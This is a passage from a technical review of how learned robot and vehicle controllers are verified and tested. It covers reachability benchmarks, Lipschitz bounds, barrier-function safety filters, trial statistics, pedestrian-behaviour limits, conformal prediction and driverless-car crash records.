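The benchmark problems are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers per network and at most 12 inputs per controller. Verifiers can analyse larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop they must pass the enclosure of possible states through the network and the plant again at every update. In the benchmark with a pole on a cart, the controller updates its command 500 times in ten seconds. No tool verified this benchmark for the full set of starting states. CORA verified it only with the range of each starting variable reduced to 40% of its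 original width, which leaves less than 3% of the set's volume.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 12 benchmarks with five tools, and the verdicts hardly changed from the previous year. The most visible progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach needed 14 minutes for one double-pendulum problem, down from 40.

### Unproved, although the simulations look safe

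The quadrotor has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. Its starting position and velocity are uncertain by 0.4 in each of six variables. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the controller meets this requirement. CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes, took almost an hour. JuliaReach could neither prove nor disprove it, although its simulations suggested that the controller works. It succeeded when the uncertainty in each variable was a hundred times smaller, which reduced the volume of the starting set to a trillionth. All three tools analysed the same controller, so their results differ only because their enclosures differ in precision.

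The spacecraft docking benchmark has four state variables and linear dynamics, but no tool has solved it. The spacecraft must keep its speed below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance to its target. The motion looked stable in CORA's simulations, but the enclosures of the reachable states grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, which no other benchmark has.

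The starting set also leaves little room for error. The closest starting position is 99 metres from the target, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the highest allowed starting speed is 0.396 m/s. An enclosure that overestimates the speed there by 0.01 m/s fails. JuliaReach found a proof after the starting velocities were halved, which keeps the initial speed below 0.2 m/s and leaves a margin of about 0.2 m/s.

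Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, certified three docking controllers, but not the one from the competition. Their controllers divide the states into small boxes and output one fixed command in each, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate a network. When the enclosure touches an unsafe state, their algorithm, ReachECO, searches backwards for an earlier step where a different command would avoid that state, and changes the command in that box. In the docking controller with the most unsafe steps in simulation, it changed the commands in 3,309 boxes, less than 0.001% of the total.

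Akinwande and colleagues tried a different improvement with CLIPPER, a verifier that treats the whole run as one long calculation. It can therefore express later states in terms of the starting state, and it can split the states at intermediate steps as well as at the start. They tested it on 12 problems adapted from the 2025 competition, four of which have specifications that appear to be false. CLIPPER certified six of the other eight, all except the quadrotor and docking problems, which no other tool in the comparison certified either.

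CORA was among those tools, although it verified the competition's version of the quadrotor. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with discrete jumps, each equal to the current rate of change times the time step. This changes the closed loop's behaviour, so a proof for one version doesn't carry over to the other.

### Training a controller to be easier to prove

In the navigation problem, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be near the origin after six seconds, without hitting an obstacle on the straight line between the two points. The organisers supplied two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using individual states, and the second with a method that takes a whole set of nearby states into account in each adjustment.

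CORA verified the second controller in 2.3 seconds and the first in 412, about 180 times as long. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for the second and 640 for the first. JuliaReach could verify only the second. The special training produced a controller whose enclosures stay small, which reduced the computation needed for the proof. It did not make an unsafe controller safe on this task, since both controllers meet the specification.

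The double-pendulum benchmark also has two controllers, called "less robust" and "more robust", but its results don't show which is better because the two face different specifications. The less robust one must keep all angles and speeds between −1.7 and 2 for one second, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does. The more robust one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Some of its runs start at 1.3, and all three tools that tried it showed that it violates its specification.

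### When the timing or the pilot changes the verdict

The single pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. Three tools proved that it does when the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, immrax found a run that was still above 1 radian after 0.5 seconds. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops.

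Faster updates do not make the pendulum's controller safer here. The controller misses the target under continuous feedback, which is the limit of ever faster updates, so it must also miss if it updates fast enough. Replacing the pendulum's computer with a much faster one could therefore invalidate the proof. The specification also fails in the version with discrete jumps that Akinwande and colleagues used.

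A benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance is similarly sensitive to a person's choices. Networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow most of this advice with any of several accelerations. The specification requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below the other one, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, the organisers also allow two simplified versions, in which the pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

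For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle acceleration and refuted it with the other. At 19.5 feet per second, they proved safety in both cases. Together, those two proofs still don't meet the full specification, because a pilot could mix accelerations in ways that neither covers.

### How simulation and proof divide the work

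A single unsafe run refutes a claim of safety, so most verifiers look for one before they attempt a proof. alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients towards a violation. If it finds none, it tries one pass of bound propagation before splitting the input region into smaller boxes. It then repeats the search within these boxes, where a counterexample may be easier to find.

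A single run is enough to disprove safety in the airplane benchmark, while a proof would have to cover the whole starting set, which spans a range of values in six variables. A run from the set's top corner breaks the limits within 0.7 seconds of flight, and three tools each reported this in less than seven seconds. DeepNNC had already found an earlier version of the problem unsafe, using a corner region with only a millionth of the starting set's volume.

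Simulations also contain small numerical errors, so a run that appears to cross a limit might not actually cross it. When CORA finds such a run, it calculates an enclosure for that run alone to check that the violation is real.

Safe simulated runs do not prove that a controller is safe. Kresse and colleagues simulated one of their controllers for a car moving in a plane 1,000 times without an unsafe run. If the runs were independent, the failure probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The verifier nevertheless found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO then took 42 seconds to change the commands in 39 boxes, and the proof succeeded. The simulated runs had almost never entered several of these boxes. The original controller may have had a rare fault that the simulations missed, or the enclosures may have been too large. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which.

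## Trials on physical robots

Trials on a physical robot involve real air currents, batteries and sensors, so they can reveal false assumptions built into both the simulator and the proof. But they are slow and expensive, so studies often report only a few dozen trials.

### Neural Lander

A drone close to the ground gets extra lift from the air its rotors push down. A controller that ignores this effect can leave the drone hovering just above the floor. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the extra force from the drone's height, velocity, tilt and motor commands. The training data came from a single piloted flight of about six minutes. A conventional controller, not the network, chooses the motor commands, after subtracting the predicted force from the force it needs.

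Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, L, lets the controller calculate a motor command from a predicted force that itself depends on that command. The controller feeds the previous command to the network, calculates a new one from the predicted force, and repeats. This converges if σ × L < 1, where σ is the largest factor by which converting forces into motor commands can amplify a change. If σ × L is 0.5, ten repetitions shrink the error about a thousandfold. Shi and colleagues keep L below a chosen limit with spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights.

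Their stability theorem also requires that the desired path is bounded, that the network's prediction error never exceeds some ε, and that the motor command changes between updates by at most ρ times the tracking error (a combination of position and velocity errors). If the feedback gain K is larger than Lρ, the tracking error shrinks exponentially to at most ε/(K − Lρ). A smaller L therefore improves the bound, unless it makes the network too smooth to fit the air flow and so raises ε. To prove safety, an engineer would also have to show that the remaining position error is smaller than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

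Two of these conditions are hard to establish. The bound ε must hold throughout the operating region, but Shi and colleagues only cite evidence that networks usually generalise well to data similar to their training data. The condition on command changes cannot hold exactly on a curved path, because it allows no change when the tracking error is zero, yet the motors must adjust to follow the curve. Their argument for this condition instead supports a fixed limit c on the change. The same calculation then gives a final error of (ε + Lc)/K, so the drone still tracks its path, but less closely.

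Over ten flights, the learned model reduced the height error at landing from 0.13 metres to zero. On an elliptical path that passed partly over a table, where the extra lift ends abruptly at the edge, the height error fell from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. Both comparisons are with a controller that has no network, so they show the benefit of the learned model, not of the Lipschitz limit. The evidence for the limit is Shi and colleagues' report that the drone could crash without spectral normalisation, but they do not say how often it did.

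### How hard a robot pushes back

On a humanoid robot, the slope of the policy also affects how stiff the joints are. The policy outputs a target position for each joint, and the motor pulls the joint towards it with stiffness k. If someone pushes a joint by a small angle d, the policy moves the target by Jd, where J is the policy's slope, and the motor resists with a torque of k(1 − J)d. With k = 100 N·m per radian, the joint's effective stiffness is 60 N·m per radian when J = 0.4 and 140 when J = −0.4.

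A tighter Lipschitz limit forces J towards zero and the stiffness towards 100, so it cannot make the joint softer than its motor. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* therefore limits the combined stiffness k(1 − J) instead of J. The researchers pulled the robot's hand, dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied to it, and had the robot step onto a foam pad. They report better resistance to impacts and fewer oscillations. Their training only penalises excess stiffness in sampled states, so it does not guarantee the limit.

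### Safety filters on drones and walking robots

For a control-affine plant, the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the command, so a filter can solve a small convex problem many times a second. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports a filter that does this 250 times a second on a drone's onboard computer. In three flights among nine cylindrical obstacles, the filter steered the drone sideways around those in its path. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's state, so the flights did not test the filter against onboard sensor errors.

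In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38-gram drone past two obstacles against a wind of 7.6 m/s. During the flight, a small network learned how the wind changed the dynamics. The filter needed a bound on this network's error, but the error could not be measured directly because the true effect of the wind was unknown. The drone could only measure how far its predicted states were from the real ones.

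A Lipschitz argument bounds the network's error using the error in the predicted state. If the network's error is large at one moment and can change only slowly, it stays large for a while, and the predicted state drifts away from the measured one. If q bounds the error in the predicted state, R is the fastest rate at which the network's error can change, and L is the network's Lipschitz constant, then the network's error is at most R/2 + (L + 2)q. With R = 1, L = 0.4 and q = 0.05, this is 0.62, of which 0.5 comes from the first term, which better predictions cannot reduce. That term is large because the proof compares states one second apart. A shorter interval would shrink it but multiply q by a larger number.

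The value of q comes from conformal prediction, which estimates a bound from the distribution of recent errors, so the guarantee is statistical. In their simulations, Pan and colleagues set the confidence level to 60% at any given moment. An error outside the bound does not necessarily cause a collision, but this level gives little assurance about a whole flight.

A robot can also leave its certified set without an accident. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested each method on a delivery robot in ten random obstacle layouts. The best planner without a filter succeeded in seven of them. In one run with filters, the barrier values occasionally fell slightly below zero, where the invariance guarantee no longer applies. The robot did not collide, partly because the filter treated each obstacle as larger than it was.

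*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports 180 episodes with a wheeled robot whose filter uses only camera images. The filter raised the share of episodes without a collision, but each combination of policy, filter setting and environment had only ten episodes. *Shield-Loco* (2026) corrects a four-legged robot's foot placement, and all its hardware runs succeeded. *FAITH* (2026) shows a humanoid recovering from a push while avoiding boxes. The paper describes these tests as qualitative and states that the learned filter has no formal guarantee.

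### Monitors for robots that learn from demonstrations

Two 2026 studies from the University of New Hampshire add a monitor to a robot arm that learns from camera images and about 40 human demonstrations. Neither uses a detailed model of the arm and the objects it handles.

In *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026), the arm is in the safe set when the object is in the camera's view and looks similar to how it looked in the demonstrations. When the arm approaches the boundary of this set, the monitor replaces the policy's command with the nearest one that satisfies a barrier condition.

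In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) add a third requirement, that the gripper is well placed to grasp the object. They train a network Q to predict the lowest combined score between now and the end of the task. If Q is negative for a proposed command, the monitor changes the command in small steps that increase Q, stopping when Q is no longer negative or after ten steps. The training data comes from about 500 simulated runs per task, roughly 40% of them failures.

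| Task on the real robot | Trials per condition | Success without monitor | Success with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy sorting | unclear | 50–70% | 82–87% |
| Candy sorting, with disturbances | unclear | 42–58% | 79–84% |
| Candy picking (TAIL-Safe) | 50 | 25% | 100% |
| Pick-and-place (TAIL-Safe) | 50 | 20% | 100% |

The disturbances in candy sorting were unfamiliar starting positions with interference during the run, new distracting objects, or both. The TAIL-Safe trials moved objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30 degrees, the same limits as in the training data. Ahmed and Begum found Q unreliable beyond those limits.

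Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. TAIL-Safe reports a 25% success rate over 50 trials, which would be 12.5 successes. For candy sorting, the text gives 20, 30 and 50 real trials, but the columns of the results table are headed 60, 100 and 120. One success rate in the first column is 84%, which is impossible with either 20 or 60 trials. Both studies report task success but no separate rate of safety violations, so a missed candy counts the same as a dangerous collision.

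Under the "execution guarantee" in *To Do or Not to Do*, a policy achieves its best possible success rate from within the safe set, but it can still fail. The paper also gives a stronger formula, under which an arm that stays in the set always reaches its goal. However, 13–18% of undisturbed trials failed despite the monitor, which suggests that either the arm left the set or this formula is false. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not account for whether a grasp is possible.

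The proof has another gap because it requires a Lipschitz continuous safety function, but the visibility score jumps to zero when the object leaves the image. The barrier condition is also printed with its inequality reversed, so at the boundary it would forbid moving back into the set. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the condition correctly.

Ahmed and Begum call TAIL-Safe's safe set "empirical" and do not claim formal invariance, because without the dynamics they cannot prove that a corrected command keeps the robot in the set. They also tested how much the Lipschitz limit helps the correction, starting from 200 unsafe states. The correction succeeded in 20% of cases with an unconstrained Q, 35% with the limit, and 100% once training also made Q slope upwards towards the demonstrated commands. A Lipschitz limit prevents abrupt changes in Q but does not ensure that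 Q has a gradient for the correction to follow, since even a constant function satisfies the limit.

### Checking a Lipschitz limit by sampling

Ahmed and Begum state that Q has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.5. They checked this by making small changes to 10,000 random inputs, and the steepest slope they found was 2.31. A slope above 2.5 would have refuted the bound, but this result shows only that the true constant is at least 2.31.

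Sampling is especially weak here because Q has 157 inputs. A steep region that spans 90% of the range of every input would fill less than a ten-millionth of the input space, so 10,000 uniform samples would almost certainly miss it.

A proof would have to use the network's weights. According to the paper, spectral normalisation gives each of the four layers a norm of 1, and the activation functions have slopes below 1. The Lipschitz constant would then be at most 1, but the measured value is 2.31, so at least one layer must have had a larger norm than intended. Multiplying the four exact norms would give a valid bound and might settle whether 2.5 is correct.

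Ahmed and Begum also argue that the Lipschitz limit stops small errors in the rendered image from suddenly changing the monitor's verdict. But Q receives 128 image features from a separate network, and a limit on Q does not restrict how fast those features change with the image. Even with a limit on both networks, a small error can change the verdict when Q is close to zero.

TAIL-Safe uses the constant 2.5 again to prove that each correction step increases Q. That proof requires a limit on how fast the slope of Q changes, but 2.5 limits only the slope itself. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a smoothed activation function whose slope never exceeds 1, but whose curvature grows without limit as the smoothing gets narrower. TAIL-Safe uses smooth activations with a fixed width, so a different constant, calculated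 from the layer norms and that width, could repair the proof for small enough steps.

### What 50 clean trials show

If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

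| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

TAIL-Safe's 50 failure-free trials on each task are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Bounding the rate at 0.1% would take 3,000 failure-free trials, or 50 hours at one minute per trial. Bounding the rate of the rarest road accidents requires far more evidence.

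The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose that, because of the lighting, the robot fails every trial on one day in ten and never fails on the other days. Fifty trials on a single day then have a 90% chance of showing no failures, although the long-run failure rate is 10%. Spreading the trials over many days would make them more informative.

The policy and its monitor must also stay the same. If an engineer retrains the network or adjusts the monitor after a failure, the count restarts from zero. Finally, the circumstances must match those tested. For TAIL-Safe, these include the mix of object positions and the limits on displacement and rotation.

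Li and colleagues reported 50 successful drone flights but excluded crashes they blamed on batteries or tracking, so the 5.8% bound on the failure rate covers only other kinds of failure. If they excluded three crashes, for example, counting them would give three failures in 53 flights and a bound of about 14%. The higher figure is more relevant to anyone whose drone may also run low on battery.

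When some trials fail, the same method sets the bound at the failure rate that would give a result this good or better 5% of the time. For one failure in 50 trials, the bound is 9.1%. Ahmed and Begum report no confidence bounds on their success rates. Ahmed and colleagues attach ± values to their results under disturbances, including one of 80% ± 0. These ± values cannot be confidence intervals, because an 80% success rate has an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way even with 50 trials. They probably show how much the rate varied between groups of trials.

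Fifty trials are enough to show that TAIL-Safe's monitor helps. The pick-and-place policy succeeds at most about a third of the time without the monitor and at least 94% of the time with it, with 95% confidence in each bound.

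## Recorded human behaviour as a test of worst-case assumptions

A car or delivery robot shares its space with people, and their next move cannot be calculated in advance. A safety proof therefore has to assume a limit on their behaviour, such as a maximum braking rate or walking speed. Recordings of real traffic can show whether people stay within that limit.

### A formula for following distance

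*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS requires only that a car never cause an accident, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car surrounded by others on a motorway, for example, cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS turns five rules of careful driving into formulas, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

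In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower brakes only after a response time ρ, during which it may even be accelerating. Let v and v′ be the speeds of the follower and the car ahead, a the follower's largest acceleration, b the braking it can guarantee, and B the hardest braking of the car ahead. The minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v′²/(2B),

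or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives an example with two cars at 50 km/h, a response time of 2 seconds, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If the follower doesn't accelerate, the gap must be at least 27.8 + 24.1 − 12.1 ≈ 40 metres. If it might accelerate at 3.4 m/s², which an ordinary car can do at low speed, the gap grows to 76 metres. If we assume that the follower obeys a 50 km/h speed limit, the gap returns to 40 metres.

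The proof resembles the one for invariant sets. When the gap falls to d, the follower must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. By the definition of d, no collision can happen while it does so, and the argument then starts again from a safe situation. With several cars, each one limits the follower's acceleration, and the follower obeys the lowest limit.

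The follower cannot know B. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². The table shows how the gap depends on B if the follower doesn't accelerate.

| Assumed hardest braking of the car ahead | Gap at 50 km/h | Gap at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 116 m |
| 12 m/s² | 44 m | 135 m |
| No limit | 52 m | 173 m |

Suppose the follower keeps 40 metres and the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8. If the follower responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows, it hits the other car at about 20 km/h. With no limit on B, the follower has to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values. B then becomes a rule about what a driver may reasonably assume, and the proof shows that the follower is not to blame, though people could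 still be hurt.

### Sets of possible movements

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich calculates the reachable set of every other road user and lets the automated vehicle execute only plans that avoid all these sets. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) derives the sets from physical limits and traffic rules. The method assumes, for example, that vehicles have a maximum acceleration, exceed the speed limit by at most a chosen factor, do not reverse, and keep a safe distance when they follow the automated car. It calculates a reachable set for each group of limits and takes the intersection. It also adds imaginary road users at the edge of the sensors' view, because a real one could emerge from there.

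Liu, Roehm and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2.0 m/s and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s² in any direction. Someone walking at a constant velocity of 1.4 m/s will be 2.8 metres further on after two seconds. An acceleration of 0.6 m/s² can shift that position by at most ½ × 0.6 × 2² = 1.2 metres, so the person must be within 1.2 metres of it. With only the speed limit, the person could be anywhere within 4 metres of the starting point, an area about 11 times as large.

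Before executing a command, the robot checks whether it could still brake to a stop afterwards without touching any pedestrian's set. If not, it carries out the braking manoeuvre it verified at the previous step. It therefore always has a verified way to stop, and if the limits hold, it will be stationary in any collision.

In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues add the assumption that pedestrians stay off the road except where they may cross. Their program drops this assumption for anyone who has stepped onto the road or is walking too fast to stop at the kerb, and raises the assumed speed and acceleration limits for anyone who exceeds them. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the group's prediction tool, likewise removes an assumption for a road user who violates it, which enlarges the predicted area and leaves the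 automated car less room. But the correction comes only after the violation, and Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that a collision for which the automated car is responsible might then be inevitable.

### Checking the limits against recordings

Liu and colleagues tested their pedestrian limits on video recordings of 420 people on a street in Zurich. For each of 20,084 test cases, they calculated a person's reachable set for the next 1.6 seconds and checked whether the person stayed inside it. In 241 cases, or 1.2%, the person left the set. In 229 of these, the person moved faster than 2.0 m/s, and in the other 12, the person changed direction too sharply.

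The cases are not independent. There were about 48 per person, so a few people in a hurry could account for most of the failures. The test also favoured the acceleration limit, because Liu and colleagues had chosen it from the same recordings. The limit seems low for people in general, since someone walking at 1.4 m/s who slows down at 0.6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds to stop, but most people can stop within a step or two.

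Koschi and colleagues used the same two limits on 389 people from the Zurich recordings, and every one of them stayed inside the predicted sets. The two results are compatible because the second test allowed for larger measurement errors, which enlarge the sets, and the method raises the speed limit for anyone already walking faster than the limit. In another test, with 11 pedestrians recorded from a moving car, coverage was again 100%, but the test allowed for errors of up to 1.5 m/s in the measured speed, about walking pace. A large enough set contains any behaviour, so a coverage figure means little without the size of the set.

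Drivers break the distance rule far more often. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked 14.3 million data points from the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which contains traffic recorded by Waymo's vehicles, against a safety-distance rule. Just over half of the drivers always kept the distance, and the rest fell short, mostly by a little. Some of the worst apparent violations were perception errors, in which the detected outlines of two vehicles overlapped. Even so, predictions will often have to drop the assumption that other drivers keep their distance.

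None of these tests measures how hard drivers can brake. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* proposes fitting the RSS parameters to recordings of everyday driving, largely without collision data. This can bring an automated car's following distance closer to what people are used to. But everyday driving contains few emergency stops, so the hardest braking in such a dataset may be well below the 12 m/s² that a car can reach.

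### The cost of wider limits

Liu and colleagues also simulated a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s that had to cross an area with 25 or 60 pedestrians. They compared their method with two that drop the acceleration limit and assume that anyone may move at full speed in any direction at any moment. One, a safety field based on an industrial standard, slows the robot before stopping it. The other only stops it. The table gives the robot's average speed in m/s over ten runs.

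| Assumption about pedestrians | 25 people, same direction | 60 people, same direction | 60 people, crossing | 60 people, oncoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited speed and acceleration | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Full speed in any direction, robot slows first | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Full speed in any direction, robot only stops | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

When the robot moved in the same direction as a dense crowd, dropping the assumed limit on pedestrians' acceleration cut its speed by more than two thirds. Against the crowd, the most cautious robot took almost nine minutes to travel 23 metres. Dropping the limit would have covered the 12 sharp turns in the Zurich recordings, but not the 229 cases of fast walking unless the assumed top speed was also raised.

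No moving robot hit anyone under any of the three assumptions. This is weak evidence of safety in real crowds, because the simulated pedestrians actively avoided the robot.

Worst-case assumptions can also make automated cars too cautious. In an example from *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023), the predicted set for one pedestrian on a zebra crossing is so large that two approaching cars both have to wait. The paper builds smaller sets from recordings of people behaving in a similar way. *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, by Ahn and Kim, reports that most earlier simulation studies found RSS safe but harmful to traffic flow, because it required longer gaps than necessary.

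### Conformal prediction

If a limit that covers everyone is impractical, an engineer can instead choose a margin that covers, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction calculates this margin from recorded errors, without a model of how people behave. For a car that must avoid a pedestrian, it works as follows.

1. Choose a program that predicts the pedestrian's path, and do not change it afterwards.
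2. Take N recordings that played no part in building the program. For each one, note the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any time.
3. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability α, the margin r is the error in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Plan a path that stays at least r plus the required clearance from the predicted path at every moment.

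With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the new pedestrian comes from the same population as the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the margin. The argument holds for any predictor, although a poor one gives a large margin.

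The number of recordings also limits how small α can be. With 99 recordings and α = 0.001, the margin given by the formula would be the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin is valid. This α requires at least 999 recordings, and a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a margin that is too small. With 1,000 recordings, a stricter version uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st, so that the margin covers at least 90% of future cases with 95% confidence.

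### Why interaction breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the new pedestrian to behave like the recorded ones. Suppose engineers record people in front of a cautious car that stays several metres away. Most people keep walking, the errors are small, and the calculated margin is half a metre. A car that uses this margin passes much closer, so people hesitate, step back or hurry, and the errors exceed half a metre. New recordings would give a larger margin, but the car would then drive differently and people would change their behaviour again.

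Simulators have a similar weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator could predict the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly and still be wrong about a new one. If the new policy occasionally does something that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not include their reaction.

A reachable set based on a top speed avoids this problem as long as no one exceeds that speed, because the set already includes every reaction within the limit. But the test of the limit depends on the circumstances, since people on a Zurich street may walk more calmly than people startled by a robot.

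Some shifts have causes that a car can observe. *When Environments Shift* (2026) assumes that behaviour depends on a measurable quantity such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic trajectories for the current density, and conformal prediction calculates the margin from them. The method was safe in simulator tests, but its guarantee depends on how well the synthetic trajectories match real ones.

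### Limiting the shift with Lipschitz constants

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in people's behaviour that the controller itself causes. Its method changes the policy in small steps and enlarges the margin to allow for people's reaction to each step.

Their proof makes three assumptions. First, the movements of the car and the pedestrian have known Lipschitz constants, so if no command changes by more than d, the pedestrian's path shifts by at most βd for a known β. Second, the planner is Lipschitz continuous, so changing the margin by one metre changes each command by at most a known amount. Multiplying this amount by β gives κ, the largest shift in the pedestrian's path per metre of change in the margin. Third, the engineer starts with a margin known to be safe, which may be very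 large.

In each round, the car drives with the current margin r while the engineer records people's behaviour and calculates the conformal margin q. The new margin r′ has to cover q plus the possible reaction to the change:

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For example, with r = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.5, the new margin is 1.33 metres. Reducing the margin by 0.67 metres can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.33 metres, and adding this shift to q gives 1.33 metres. The next round starts from this margin with new recordings. When q is larger than r, the inequality has a solution only for κ below 1. The proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3.

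Both experiments were simulated, with a coverage target of 90%. In the first, a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the prediction is based on the pedestrian walking straight on. With 1,000 runs per round, the margin shrank and settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within it as often as required. When the researchers recalculated the margin each round without allowing for the pedestrian's reaction, it covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early rounds. A margin of 0.54 metres, calculated once and never updated, also covered almost none. But a pedestrian who leaves the predicted area by backing away from the car makes a collision less likely.

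The weak point is the constant β. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that their formula for it grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the simulated pedestrian and a plan of 50 steps, the formula gives a β of about 190, even if the car always stays at least 0.8 metres away. With that value, κ is below 1 only if a one-metre change in the margin changes each velocity command by no more than about 0.005 m/s, which moves the car's path by less than three centimetres. A car driving along the edge of the margin has to move much further than that, so the experiment must have used a far smaller β. The researchers suggest estimating β from the steepest slopes between tested margins. Like the other Lipschitz constants estimated from samples, this estimate can be too low, and it needs assumptions of its own.

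In the second experiment, a quadcopter flew among five others. After one update its margin fell from 8 to 3.82 metres, and by the fifth it was about 1 metre. Its score for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68. The margins settled even though κ was 0.6, too high for the convergence proof to apply. No quadcopter collided under any of the four rules tested, including those that ignore reactions, because the other five had learned to avoid collisions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce an overly cautious margin, but not that it prevents accidents.

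The guarantee for the five quadcopters is also weaker than the paper claims. The researchers calculated a 90% margin for each quadcopter and used the largest. This covers each one with a probability of at least 90%, but the chance that at least one quadcopter's error exceeds the margin could be as high as 50%. They could have guaranteed 90% for the whole group by recording the largest error among all five in each run and calculating a single margin from those errors.

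Using the method on a street would require new recordings of real people after every policy update. If the numbers matched those in the first simulation, each round would need 1,000 recordings.

### Refuting a limit and establishing one

One person running for a bus disproves the claim that pedestrians never exceed 2.0 m/s, so a proof that relies on this limit does not apply to streets where people run.

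A dataset can also show how often pedestrians break a limit, for people and places like those recorded. When it contains no violations, the 3/n rule from the robot trials gives an upper bound on that rate. If the 389 people in Zurich had been a fresh random sample, up to 0.8% of similar pedestrians could still break the limits. But the acceleration limit came from the same recordings, so the true figure could be higher.

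More recordings reduce this bound but never bring it to zero. The fastest person in a dataset gives only a lower bound on how fast people can move. A limit that always holds must rest on something outside the data, such as physics. Tyre grip, for example, limits how hard a car can brake. An operator can also restrict how people move instead of predicting it. Liu and colleagues suggest using their robot in closed environments such as production plants, where an operator can require everyone to walk.

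## Crash records of deployed driverless cars

A driverless taxi has to cope with whatever people do on a public street, where nobody can require them to walk slowly. The crash records of these taxis are the largest body of evidence on how learned controllers behave among people. The records cover the whole service, including sensors and the remote staff who advise a car in unusual situations, so they cannot show what any single network contributes.

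By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
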